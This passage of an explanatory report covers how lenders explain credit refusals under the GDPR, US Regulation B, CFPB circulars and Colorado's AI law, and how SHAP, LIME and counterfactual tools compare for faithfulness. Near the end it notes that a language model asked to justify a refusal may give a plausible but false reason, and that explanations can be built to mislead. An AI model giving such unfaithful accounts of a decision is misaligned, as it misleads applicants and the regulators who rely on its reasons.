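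These guarantees come from the structure of the tree. A decision tree sorts applicants into boxes through a series of splits, such as savings above or below 100 marks, and everyone in a box gets the same result. The advice therefore holds throughout the box that contains the counterfactual. For the invented scorecard, the guarantee would simply be that utilisation of 42% or less is enough, provided that credit history gets no shorter and inquiries do not increase.

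For other models the region may be too small for anyone to realistically stay inside, though a card would at least show this. Günther and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Peter VanNostrand and colleagues as evidence that people understand counterfactuals more easily when they are given as regions, but leave user tests of the cards to future work.

Cards would require more work from companies than the original method, because a company would have to analyse its model's behaviour across a region instead of at one point. A legal duty to state how far an explanation holds could therefore create demand for deeper analysis of models. That analysis would still cover only cases close to the applicant's own, so it would not amount to an alignment audit.

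### When the refusal itself is wrong

Recourse assumes that the refusal was correct. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that researchers have neglected contestation, which starts from the belief that the refusal was wrong. This neglect is strange because the field draws its legal justification from the GDPR. Article 22 gives people a right to contest a decision, but Wachter and colleagues concluded that helping people get a better result next time did not appear to be an aim of the GDPR.

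Freiesleben and colleagues use the lender's own aims to define when a decision is wrong. A lender wants to approve people who will repay. Since it cannot know who will, it estimates each applicant's probability of repayment and approves those above a threshold. A refusal can be wrong either because the applicant would have repaid or because accurate data and an accurate estimate would have put them above the threshold.

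Their main example is a decision tree trained on a standard set of German credit records. The tree refused an applicant who had asked for 1,344 but would have accepted the same person asking for 1,382. Few people would expect asking for 38 more to help, so the counterfactual suggests a mistake, but it doesn't show where the mistake is. The tree may have been wrong to refuse the smaller loan, or right to refuse it and wrong to accept the larger one. If accepting the larger loan was the mistake, the applicant has found a fault in the model but has no grounds for getting the loan.

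LIME has a similar limit. For the same applicant, it gave the requested amount a positive weight, although one would expect asking for more to make approval less likely. If that expectation is correct and LIME describes the model closely enough, some of the model's probabilities for similar applicants must be inaccurate. But they can be inaccurate without putting anyone on the wrong side of the threshold.

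Anchors, another explanation method, searches for conditions that almost guarantee the model's decision for similar applicants, such as a particular account status combined with a loan of more than 31.5 months. An applicant may know a good reason why some people who meet those conditions deserve approval. If enough people meet the conditions and deserve approval for that reason, the model wrongly rejects at least one of them, though not necessarily the applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that these limits remain even when the applicant's expectations are correct.

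They describe three kinds of evidence that could justify a reversal. The simplest is an error in the applicant's data. If the same model approves the applicant once the data is corrected, the lender can defend its refusal only by doubting its own model. The invented applicant would be in this position if two of the three inquiries on file belonged to somebody else. To find such errors, people would need to see the data the lender used and try other values on the model.

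A counterfactual can help here, as Wachter and colleagues argued, by pointing the applicant to a record worth checking. Whether it does depends on how distance is measured. If lender A reports only the nearest change, the applicant learns about credit history and has no reason to look at the inquiries.

People can also offer evidence that the model did not use. If a school accuses a student of cheating on an essay because of an algorithm's output, the student could produce earlier drafts or the version history. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, for an ideal model, additional information never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, which is a reason to take such evidence into account. In practice, an organisation rarely has a formula for weighing facts outside its model, so the person has to persuade someone that those facts matter.

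The remaining kind of evidence is predictive multiplicity, where equally good models give different predictions for the same person. Developers can usually train many models on the same data that are about equally accurate but differ in details as arbitrary as a random starting number. Suppose 60 of 100 such models would refuse the applicant and 40 would approve. Whichever decision is correct, at least 40 of the models are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about this applicant.

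That seems a good reason for a human to look at the case again, but a weaker one than a proven data error. The 40% applies to a model picked at random, and the lender's own model may be one of the 60 that got the answer right.

Freiesleben and colleagues write that contestation has been neglected partly because the law differs between countries, technical researchers may feel uncomfortable with legal concepts, and organisations have little incentive to give people evidence against their decisions. They consider the lack of clear formal definitions more fundamental, and wrote their paper to provide them. The incentives may be harder to fix. Offering recourse may bring a lender a customer who accepts the refusal and returns with less debt, but helping people contest its decisions leaves it with more disputes to deal with.

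Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all three kinds of evidence, based on its rules about accurate data, the right to give one's point of view and a broad reading of the right to explanation. The CJEU's rulings on credit scoring do not go that far. They acknowledge that compliance would be expensive, because lenders would have to train extra models, let applicants query them and review whatever people send in. They reply that it may be questionable whether an organisation that cannot support contestation should automate the decision at all.

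They expect their main conclusion to also hold for explanations based on a model's internal computation. If they are right, stronger enforcement of the right to contest would increase spending on data access, alternative models and human review, but would do little for research into models' internal workings.

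## Reasons for credit denial in United States law

A 1976 amendment to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which prohibits discrimination in lending, requires lenders in the United States to give reasons for refusing credit. At the time, most lenders still relied on loan officers or simple scorecards. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator for consumer finance, writes and interprets the detailed rules in Regulation B.

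A creditor has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses credit or worsens the terms of an existing account, it must send an adverse action notice that either gives its specific reasons or tells the applicant of their right to get them. The GDPR's right to an explanation applies to automated decisions, and people like CK have to ask for one. The American duty also applies to decisions made by a loan officer, and every refused consumer gets a notice without having to ask.

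Lawmakers wanted to give applicants reasons they could use. The 1976 legislative history, quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, contrasts useful reasons, such as a short time living in the area, a recent change of job or already overstretched finances, with a bare statement that someone does not meet a lender's standards. The Senate committee also expected the duty to discourage discrimination, since lenders would know they had to explain their decisions, and to give people a chance to correct a lender's mistakes. The law was therefore meant to support both recourse and contestation from the start.

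### What the notice has to contain

Regulation B requires a lender to give specific reasons for a denial, including the principal ones. A lender cannot simply cite its internal policies or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, as the trade association America's Credit Unions explains in *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* The lender in the invented scorecard example would break this rule if it wrote only that the applicant's score of 642 was below the qualifying score of 660.

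The CFPB's official commentary on the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". This is in effect a faithfulness requirement, and the false letter about job tenure would violate it. A lender must disclose a principal reason even when the applicant may not see how it relates to repayment, and may not substitute a more convincing one. The commentary gives the age of a car as an example of such a reason.

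However, a faithful notice can still contain very little. A creditor "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant", and may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The invented applicant's notice could contain only the words "recent credit inquiries", and the applicant would have to guess that three was too many. No specific number of reasons is required, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant, so four is the usual maximum.

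The reasons must also come from the stage of the process at which the application failed:

| How the lender reached the refusal | What the reasons must relate to |
|---|---|
| A credit score alone | Factors the system scored |
| A loan officer's judgement alone | Factors in the file that the officer reviewed |
| A passing score, then refusal by an officer | Factors the officer reviewed, even if the system scored them too |
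| A borderline score, then refusal by an officer | Factors from both stages |
| An automatic refusal, for example because of a bankruptcy | That specific factor |

A lender needs good records of its own process to follow these rules. If it uses a scorecard, it can follow them without research into how models work.

Many lenders start from the sample forms in Appendix C of Regulation B, which include a checklist of common reasons for denial. The forms are illustrative and, according to the appendix, may not suit every creditor. A lender whose real reason is not on the list has to add it rather than tick the closest box.

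When a lender has used a credit score from a credit bureau, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) also requires it to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of inquiries is one of them. These factors explain the bureau's score, not the lender's decision, so the CFPB does not accept them as a substitute for the reasons that ECOA requires. For example, if an applicant's score was low mainly because of missed payments, but the lender refused the loan because the applicant earned too little, the letter should give missed payments as a key factor and income as the reason for refusal.

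The FCRA notice also helps people find errors. According to the Federal Reserve, the notice must name the bureau that supplied the information and state that the applicant can get a free copy of their credit report. It must also state that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot give the reasons for it. The applicant can check the data in the report, but only the lender knows how it used that data.

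### Two true reasons for one refusal

A lender that uses a scoring system has to decide which factors were the "principal" ones. The commentary does not require a particular method, but it describes two that are acceptable. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average and select the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below it. One method uses the average for all applicants, and the other uses the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark.

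The hypothetical applicant has 60% card utilisation, 4 years of credit history and 3 recent inquiries. Suppose the lender's applicants as a whole average 50% utilisation, 12 years of history and 2 inquiries, instead of the averages used earlier. Those who barely passed average 30% utilisation, 5 years of history and 4 inquiries.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average points, all applicants | Shortfall | Average points, barely passed | Shortfall |
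|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card utilisation | −60 | −50 | 10 | −30 | 30 |
| Credit history | 32 | 96 | 64 | 40 | 8 |
| Recent inquiries | −30 | −20 | 10 | −40 | None (10 points better) |
| Total score, including the starting 700 | 642 | 726 | 84 | 670 | 28 |

Short credit history is by far the main reason for the denial when the applicant is compared with all applicants, but card utilisation is the main reason when the comparison is with people who barely passed. Both lists of reasons are true of the same model and the same person, and the lender may use either. Nothing in the model determines which comparison is right, as with the choice of baseline in feature attribution.

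As with the nearest counterfactual, the choice of comparison group affects whether the applicant waits for a longer history or pays off some card debt. Comparing the applicant with people who barely passed seems more useful for recourse, because a comparison with everyone may mostly reflect the strongest applicants, whose scores are far higher than they needed.

But the more helpful comparison, with people who barely passed, can hide a mistake. Suppose again that two of the applicant's three inquiries belong to somebody else, so the correct score is 662 and the applicant should have passed. People who barely passed had four inquiries on average, so the applicant's three look better by comparison. The notice would therefore omit inquiries, even though correcting them would reverse the decision. In the comparison with all applicants, inquiries tie for second place, so a notice with three reasons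 would include them.

A lender that scores applicants on only three factors can avoid much of the problem by listing every factor that lowered the applicant's score. When a lender uses fifty factors but lists only four, which four the applicant sees depends on the comparison group.

The commentary's method compares an applicant's points with the average points, which may differ from the points an average applicant would receive. The two are equal on the invented scorecard because every extra year of history adds 8 points. But suppose a scorecard gave 100 points for at least 10 years of history and none for less. If half the applicants had 4 years and half had 20, the average history would be 12 years, which earns 100 points, but the average number of points would be 50. A lender that used the points for the average applicant would calculate a shortfall of 100 points instead of 50 for everyone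 with 4 years of history.

For a scorecard that adds up points, the comparison with all applicants is the same calculation that Lundberg and Lee use for linear models, with the sign reversed. The commentary contained this comparison well before their 2017 paper, and it was already part of the regulation when the CFPB republished it as *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011). Demand for attribution research arises when a lender adopts a model whose factors interact, because such a model has no separate points for each factor until some method assigns them. The commentary also accepts other methods with results "substantially similar" to either comparison, but it does not define how similar they must be.

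A counterfactual explanation of the kind the CJEU suggested might not satisfy these rules. A lender could truthfully tell the applicant that they would have passed with 42% utilisation, but if it identifies credit history as a principal reason for the denial, it must state that too. Conversely, a notice reading "length of credit history" can satisfy Regulation B, but it would probably have given CK too little information about how the agency used her data.

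### Complex models and the CFPB's circulars

By the early 2020s some lenders were using machine-learning models whose decisions they could not easily explain. The CFPB responded in May 2022 with Circular 2022-03, stating that a lender could not excuse a failure to give specific reasons by arguing that its technology was too complicated, opaque or new (*CFPB Issues Warning to Lenders Using AI for Credit Decisioning*, CU Times, 2022). In a footnote, the CFPB described post-hoc explanations as approximations of the model. It said that lenders relying on them still had to be able to validate their accuracy, and warned that this might not be possible for less interpretable models.

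That footnote is the closest American credit regulators came to asking for research on faithfulness. But a lender could avoid the difficulty by choosing a simpler model, as under the GDPR.

Observers disagreed about how much would change. In *AI Adverse-Action Requirements* (2022), the consultancy Federal Financial Analytics told lenders with complex systems to work out as quickly as possible how to issue compliant notices, and to fix any opacity that prevented them from doing so. Elizabeth Sullivan of CUNA, a trade association for credit unions, told CU Times that few credit unions relied exclusively on such algorithms and that the circular contained no new interpretation of Regulation B. She expected it to have minimal impact on them. Both may have been right about the lenders they had in mind, since a credit union with a points-based scorecard could already identify its reasons for denying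 credit, while a lender with a neural network would have needed substantial work to do so.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024), issued in September 2023 and later published in the Federal Register, says that lenders using AI may not rely on the checklist in the sample forms when its reasons do not accurately or specifically identify their own reasons for denying credit. The bureau was particularly concerned about models that use data from consumer surveillance. Some of this data, the CFPB (2023) noted, may have no intuitive connection to repayment.

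If a lender denied someone credit because of their shopping, "purchasing history" would be too vague a reason. The lender would have to give details such as the type of business, its location or the type of goods, according to Cooley's *CFPB Mandates Additional Specificity in Adverse Action Communications Based on AI* (2023). A lender may feed thousands of transactions into a model that condenses them into one number for spending behaviour. To name the type of shop that counted against the customer, it would have to trace the decision back through that number to the individual purchases. This requires more detailed analysis than the checklist does, but the analysis still covers only one customer's decision.

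The law firm Skadden objected that the bureau was asking for more than its own forms contain. According to *CFPB Applies Adverse Action Notification Requirement* (Skadden, 2024), none of the listed reasons is as specific as the location of a business, and a reason such as an unsatisfactory record of paying on time needs no data about particular transactions. The bureau had a good answer on accuracy, because the forms were meant to list only common factors and lenders always had to add their own. Skadden had a stronger case on specificity, because the forms show how much detail regulators had accepted for decades, and "purchasing history" is about as detailed as many of the entries.

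### What the withdrawal changed

In May 2025, under new leadership, the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including both circulars. Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) lists the withdrawn documents. By June 2026 the bureau's web page for circulars showed only *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2024-04* (2024), which concerns whistleblowers.

The legal duty remains in force because the circulars never created it. They were policy statements and did not "impose any legal requirements on external parties", according to the CFPB's *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars*. Regulation B still requires specific reasons, with no exception for complicated models, and the commentary still requires those reasons to be accurate. Other bodies, including state attorneys general and bank supervisors, can also enforce federal consumer finance law.

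The withdrawal left lenders without a clear statement of how the main regulator would apply the rule. A lender that gives "purchasing history" as its reason can now argue more easily that this is specific enough. Arguing that it owes no reason because nobody understands its model would be much harder. The withdrawal also removed the warning about validating post-hoc explanations. The general accuracy requirement remains, but there is no published CFPB instruction on how to meet it for a neural network. That probably weakened the demand for validation methods more than the demand for notices.

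### The 2026 amendments and the lawsuits

The CFPB then changed Regulation B itself, in a final rule published on 22 April 2026 that took effect on 21 July. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, none of which concerns adverse action notices: the rule removed the "effects test", narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the bureau adopted its November 2025 proposal unchanged despite about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed.

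Under the effects test, also called disparate impact, a lender could be liable for a practice that harmed a protected group without a sufficient business justification, even if the lender had not intended to discriminate. Suppose two ethnic groups repay equally well, but members of one have credit histories that average five years shorter. On the invented scorecard, this lowers their scores by 40 points on average. Each refused applicant could receive an accurate notice reading "length of credit history", and nobody would see the pattern from any single notice. To find it, a lender has to compare results across many applicants and check whether different weights would predict repayment as well with a smaller gap between the groups.

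Disparate impact was therefore a reason within American credit law to study the behaviour of a whole model, and companies sold this kind of analysis to lenders. Two of them, BLDS and SolasAI, were among the plaintiffs who sued over the new rule in May 2026. Their work includes helping lenders detect, explain and reduce bias in credit models, particularly machine-learning ones, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026). *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* (National Mortgage News) reports that the rule would affect firms that lenders hire to check their compliance.

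This counts against a simple version of the claim being tested. Credit law did create demand for more than letters to applicants, and companies went to court when the bureau removed one of the legal reasons for hiring them. But bias testing looks for a known kind of harm in a model with a narrow task, while an alignment audit looks for aims that nobody suspected. The bureau's change also weakened the incentive to examine the model as a whole but kept the duty to write to individuals. Some of that incentive remains for mortgages, because they are covered by the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in 2015.

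The CFPB now holds that ECOA prohibits only intentional discrimination. The plaintiffs argue that the bureau exceeded its authority. In their complaint, the National Fair Housing Alliance's *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026), they describe this position as contrary to fifty years of consistent authority from Congress, regulators and courts. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues, so lenders are already working under it. The final brief is due on 12 January 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) predicts that the dispute will reach the Supreme Court and that the bureau may well win there, because ECOA lacks the wording that usually supports disparate-impact claims.

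The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community development corporations filed a second lawsuit on 29 October 2026. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that they challenge the same three changes. A win in either lawsuit would restore a legal reason for bias testing but would not change the contents of adverse action notices.

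### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado has made a similar change. Its 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination would have required companies using high-risk AI systems to carry out regular impact assessments. On 14 May 2026, before those duties took effect, the state replaced that law with one that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) describes as a framework of transparency, documentation and consumer rights. The new law applies from 1 January 2027, although the firm noted in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it.

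The new law covers lending, jobs, housing, insurance, education, health care and essential public services. It applies when the output of an automated system materially influences a decision, even if a human makes the final choice. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a company must tell people beforehand that it uses such a system. Within 30 days of an adverse outcome it must also provide:

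- a plain description of the decision and the system's role in it
- a simple way to ask for more, including the system's name, version and developer and the types and sources of personal data it used
- an explanation of the person's rights to correct data and to request human review

The invented applicant would benefit most from the right to correct data. They could ask for the data the lender used, find the two inquiries that belong to somebody else and have them removed. The law does not let people demand correction of a score or prediction itself, but they can ask for a person to reconsider the decision, to the extent commercially reasonable. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) describes a duty for banks to show customers all the data that AI used to turn them down.

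Under Colorado law, the human reviewer must also have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the system's output. The reviewer must have authority to override the decision and must look at the underlying evidence, not simply defer to the system. A company can meet the information requirement with a post-hoc explanation, since the statute doesn't require it to disclose the model's weights for this purpose. The requirement could still increase demand for explanations that help a trained reader notice when a model is wrong, which a short list of factors does poorly.

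A federal notice may not be enough to comply with Colorado law. Cooley's *The New Colorado AI Act* describes a safe harbour for lenders that send notices under ECOA, but the statute requires that the federal notice also satisfy Colorado's requirements. An ordinary adverse action notice need not mention that the lender used an automated system, so most lenders will have to add to their notices.

In its September 2026 comments on the draft rules, the lenders' association AFSA (2026) said the least burdensome option was to send the usual federal notice with a separate Colorado disclosure. It argued that even this would require lenders to write the disclosure, build it into their systems, coordinate with other companies and train staff. It said human review would take more work, because lenders would need qualified reviewers, access to evidence and a way to track each case. AFSA was asking for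 more time and had reason to emphasise the burden, but its list is still useful evidence of where compliance money goes. The items are mostly administrative, and AFSA does not mention new methods for understanding models.

The attorney general's August 2026 draft rules would have required companies to explain more than the statute does. Companies would have had to state the principal reasons "with specificity" and describe the role of any human reviewers, according to the law firm Ogletree. Seyfarth, another law firm, reported that the draft also called for additional explanation when a decision relied on a risk score or an inference about the person. Such a rule would prevent a lender from giving only "low risk score" as a reason and would push it to explain what the score was based on.

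Colorado's Department of Law has since adopted its rules. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reported on 2 December that they cover loan servicing and debt collection as well as new loans. The rules also specify when a company may decline a request for human review. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Until 2030, companies generally get 60 days to fix a violation before the state can act, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

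Developers of these systems must also give their customers information about each system as a whole, including its intended uses, the categories of training data and its known limitations. Because this duty covers only known limitations, a developer must disclose the problems it has found but does not have to search for others, as an alignment audit would.

### Who can catch a false reason

An adverse action notice names a few factors in the decision on one applicant. The applicant can check the data behind those factors, since the FCRA gives them access to their credit report, but they have almost no way to check whether the factors were the actual reasons for the denial. CK at least received a score that contradicted the refusal. A notice that reads "length of credit history" gives the applicant no number to recalculate or prediction to test, and it would look the same whether that factor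 lowered the applicant's score by 64 points or not at all.

The lender can check the stated reasons, and so can a regulator that obtains its records. For the invented scorecard, this means redoing a short sum. For a complex model, an examiner can rerun the attribution software, but this only confirms that the lender reported the software's output correctly, not that the output describes the model. Martens and colleagues warn that two runs on the same applicant can produce different top factors. If that happened, the lender would struggle to show that the reasons on its notice were the principal ones. Bank examiners have questioned how lenders choose their reasons, which gives lenders some incentive to pay for more stable and better-tested methods.

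A false reason can lead the applicant to change the wrong thing or overlook an error in their file. Under ECOA, the applicant can sue for their losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages, and a class action can cost the lender more. But as under the GDPR, someone first has to suspect that the notice is wrong.

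## How lenders choose models and explanation tools to comply

A lender that must explain why it refused credit can use a model simple enough to read the reasons from, or it can use a complex model and identify them with a separate tool. It can also have a language model write the refusal letter. Any of these approaches can satisfy the law, but they create very different amounts of demand for interpretability research.

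Many lenders have moved beyond simple scorecards. FinRegLab (2023), a nonprofit that tests new technology in finance, wrote that lenders were using machine-learning models to decide applications from hundreds of thousands of consumers and small businesses every week. Banks have adopted such models more slowly for lending than for tasks like fraud detection. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which draws on discussions with large US banks, attributes this to regulatory and technical considerations, including the work of producing adverse action notices for a new kind of model.

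### Keeping the model simple

SCHUFA, the German credit agency in the CJEU's 2023 case, has switched to a score that people can recompute. The new score became available to consumers in 2026 and uses twelve criteria, such as the age of a person's oldest bank contract and the number of recent credit inquiries. The points for each criterion add up to a total between 100 and 999.

SCHUFA presented the change as a step towards transparency. The 2023 ruling also gave it a legal motive by making the agency responsible for explaining its own scores. But the CJEU has never required a formula that people can recompute, so public criticism of SCHUFA's secrecy probably played a part too.

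A public points system also makes a false formula easier to catch than it was in CK's case, because a consumer group can collect many volunteers' data and scores and check them against the published points. Applicants can also see at once whether an incorrect record has lowered their score.

The lender may combine the score with income or other data that SCHUFA never sees, and the applicant needs a separate explanation for that part. Being able to add up the points doesn't show whether they are fair or predict repayment well. A company that chooses this kind of points-based score meets its duty to explain without needing interpretability methods.

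The main argument against simple models is that lenders using them turn away people who would have repaid. In simulations by FinRegLab, machine-learning models raised approval rates by as much as 4% at the risk levels that mainstream lenders would probably accept. At 2023 volumes, that would mean about two million more credit card accounts and 150,000 more mortgages. A lender that chooses a simple model to make its letters easier to write gives up a lot of business.

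Some banks compromise by screening every application with a traditional model, then using a machine-learning model to take a "second look" at those the first model declines. This lets them gain experience with machine learning cautiously. But they still have the harder task of explaining the machine-learning model's rejections, because both models have rejected every applicant the bank turns down.

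### Adding attribution to a complex model

Attribution tools are already common in finance. In a survey of UK financial firms that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in November 2024, 81% of the firms using AI said they used some explainability method. Feature importance was the most popular at 72%, followed by SHAP at 64%. But 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, and 34% said they understood it completely. The regulators linked the partial understanding largely to models bought from other companies. The figures cover all uses of AI, not just credit, but they suggest that a firm can use an explanation tool without understanding its model well.

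In *Explainability Solution Space*, Mestre, Albert and colleagues (2026) show how a company might choose between explanation tools. Their example is a European retail bank's card-fraud model, which uses 87 inputs to score about 4.2 million transactions a day and has 200 milliseconds for each transaction. They recommend SHAP for every transaction, since it takes less than 50 milliseconds. The bank would produce counterfactuals only when a cardholder disputes a blocked payment or an analyst reviews one. Once a week, it would fit a decision tree that imitates the whole model and keep the tree's rules for auditors and regulators.

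They rate each tool from 1 to 5 on seven properties and combine the ratings into scores for compliance, users and developers. The compliance score consists of auditability and traceability, and the user score consists of comprehensibility and actionability. Fidelity, which is close to faithfulness, counts only towards the developer score. One extra point for comprehensibility adds about 0.26 to the overall total, compared with 0.10 for fidelity.

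Mestre and colleagues set these weights themselves, so the numbers don't measure what banks do. But they show how a reasonable-looking selection process can treat compliance as record-keeping and the faithfulness of explanations as an engineering concern. Under the CJEU's ruling and the CFPB's commentary, an explanation that misdescribes the decision does not comply, however good the records are.

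#### Three rankings from one model

Attribution becomes harder to judge when inputs interact. Suppose the lender replaces the invented scorecard with a model that gives the same points but subtracts another 40 from anyone with utilisation above 50% and at least three recent inquiries. The refused applicant, with 60% utilisation, 4 years of history and 3 inquiries, now scores 602 instead of 642. The average applicant from the first example, with 30% utilisation, 10 years of history and 1 inquiry, still scores 740.

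The lender could divide the 138-point gap in several sensible ways. It could start with the average applicant and swap in the refused applicant's values one at a time, or do the reverse. It could also use SHAP, which averages over the possible orders.

| Factor | Points lost, starting from the average applicant | Points lost, SHAP | Points regained, starting from the refused applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
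| Card utilisation | 30 | 50 | 70 |
| Credit history | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Recent inquiries | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 98 | 138 | 178 |

The first method never triggers the 40-point penalty, because it changes only one value at a time. The last method counts the penalty twice, since changing either utilisation or inquiries removes all of it. SHAP splits the penalty equally between the two, so only SHAP's total matches the real gap.

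Credit history is the most important reason in the first column and the least important in the last. All three columns use the same comparison applicant, so the choice of baseline does not explain the difference. The ranking also affects the advice. The refused applicant would have passed the mark of 660 with average utilisation (672) or an average number of inquiries (662), but not with an average credit history (650). A lender using the first method would give credit history as its top reason, although it is the only factor that could not have changed the result by itself.

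#### Testing the tools

In a study published in 2022, FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford University tested explanation tools from seven technology companies, along with open-source methods, on models that predict credit card default. Among other things, they checked whether changing the inputs that a tool named as reasons changed the model's prediction. Some tools identified inputs that mattered, but no tool was best at every task, and the results depended on how people used the tools.

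FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* concludes that explanation tools "hold promise" and that regulatory guidance could encourage more consistent and responsible use. By April 2026, FinRegLab was describing how lenders can validate a particular technique in the setting where they apply it. This is more demanding than buying a well-known tool and assuming it works. When lenders validate techniques this way, their duty to write letters begins to create demand for research on faithfulness.

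Attribution methods are hard to check on real credit data because the true effect of each input is unknown. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, therefore used synthetic datasets. Each had 20 inputs, most of them noise, and a known rule for how the others determined the outcome. Katakam trained neural networks on the data and compared five attribution methods, including a new one. The table gives the average share of attribution that three of the methods assigned to irrelevant inputs, so lower is better.

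| How the inputs determine the outcome | SHAP | LIME | Katakam's new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums | 16% | 17% | 7% |
| A few inputs with curved effects and some interactions | 41% | 62% | 24% |
| Mostly pairs of inputs multiplied together | 50% | 63% | 40% |

SHAP and LIME did fairly well on models that are weighted sums of their inputs, but a lender can read the reasons from such a model's formula and so has little need for either tool. Both did much worse when inputs interacted, which is the situation that leads lenders to buy such tools.

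The results probably make the tools look somewhat worse than they are, because the answer key describes how the data were generated rather than what the networks learned. On the two harder tasks, the networks fitted even the random errors in the training data, so they had probably learned to use some of the noise. A faithful attribution would give that noise some credit. Katakam, who works at the credit company Credit Karma, was also proposing the method that did best on this measure.

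The five methods performed almost equally well on a real dataset of 30,000 credit card customers. However, the comparison used rankings averaged over many people, and two tools that agree on which inputs matter in general can still give the same refused applicant different reasons.

In a 2025 paper, Eric Günther and colleagues defined an explanation as informative if it narrows down the set of models that could have produced it. They proved that a SHAP explanation is not informative if the model could be any decision tree. An applicant or auditor who sees the SHAP values for one decision, and knows nothing else about the tree, therefore learns very little about how it treats other people. To learn more, they would already have to know that the model is of a simpler kind.

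The values may still be correct for the applicant who receives them. This limitation matters less for an adverse action notice, which only has to explain one refusal, than for a regulator who hopes to understand a whole model from a sample of its explanations.

In a September 2025 paper, the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, noted that explanation techniques can be inaccurate and unstable, and that no generally accepted measure exists for judging them. It suggested that supervisors could accept some models with limited explainability if those models perform better and banks add safeguards such as closer monitoring and human oversight. If supervisors followed this advice, banks would spend more on monitoring their models and have less reason to find better explanations for them.

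Few lenders seem to have tested their explanation tools without pressure from an examiner. In January 2025 the CFPB published findings from examinations of lenders that used advanced technology, some with more than a thousand inputs in their credit models. Examiners found that lenders had not validated their methods for selecting the reasons in adverse action notices, although Regulation B had required accurate reasons for decades, and told them to do so. The lenders had paid for a way to produce the reasons refused applicants see, but not for checking their accuracy. Explanations can also be made to mislead on purpose, and a lender that never tests its tools would struggle to notice.

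### Turning the output into a letter

Attribution software produces a list of variable names and numbers, which somebody has to turn into words that an applicant can understand. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2026) tested how well developers do this and whether rules help. Their 194 participants were students on a graduate course in software engineering and machine learning. Each spent about eight hours writing a general guide to a hypothetical device and an explanation of one diagnosis. The device detects diabetic eye disease from a photograph of the eye.

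In the first experiment, participants received one of six versions of a policy on explanations. Each version was either a single sentence or a longer text with a list of specific requirements. It also stated one of two purposes (helping people work with the AI or preserving their dignity) or none. These differences had little effect. Participants often ignored the policy, and their explanations were of low quality in every group.

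The second experiment added stricter enforcement and told participants that nurses or volunteers would read the guide and patients would read the diagnosis. Participants complied with more of the policy's formal requirements, but most of their explanations still didn't suit those readers. The most common fault was writing for other developers. Others included technical errors, medical jargon and a failure to consider how a clinic would use the device. All participants had attended lectures and a lab session on explanation techniques, and most could run the software without trouble.

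Results from students working on a medical device may not apply to a bank's compliance department. Banks have lawyers and sample forms, and a list of four reasons is much easier to write than a guide for nurses. But the second experiment should concern any regulator that enforces a duty to explain by checking a list of required items, because companies may supply every item without making the explanation more useful.

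Nahar and colleagues also report that end users tend to say they don't want detailed technical explanations. They care more about whether a model was involved, which data it used and whether an outside party has audited it. If applicants feel the same way, explanation laws that focus on the reasons for one decision give them only part of what they want.

A language model can improve a letter's wording at very little cost, but what the lender gives it to work from matters more. Suppose the lender's attribution tool has already selected "recent credit inquiries", and the language model only has to turn this into a sentence about the applicant's three inquiries. The lender can compare each letter with the list of selected reasons and reject any that add or drop one. Letters that pass this check are as accurate as the attribution, but no more accurate.

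The lender could instead give the language model the application form and the refusal, and ask it to explain why. The model might then produce something like the false letter about job tenure, because short job tenure is a common reason for refusing credit. If a language model makes the credit decision itself and then gives its reasons, those reasons may not faithfully describe how it reached the decision.

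Good wording counts for more legally under this approach than under the other two, because the law requires plain explanations and any reader can tell whether a letter is plain. An applicant cannot tell whether the letter matches the credit model, and a lender can check this only if it keeps a separate record of the factors the model used.

### Validation of the whole model

US supervisors have long expected banks to check that a model works before relying on it, so banks have a reason to examine their models beyond writing refusal letters. This is evidence against the claim that compliance pays only for explanations to users. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other banking agencies, replaced guidance from 2011 and describes what these checks involve.

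Validators assess a model's design, including its assumptions and choice of data. They compare its predictions with actual outcomes and keep monitoring it as customers and economic conditions change. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get changes made.

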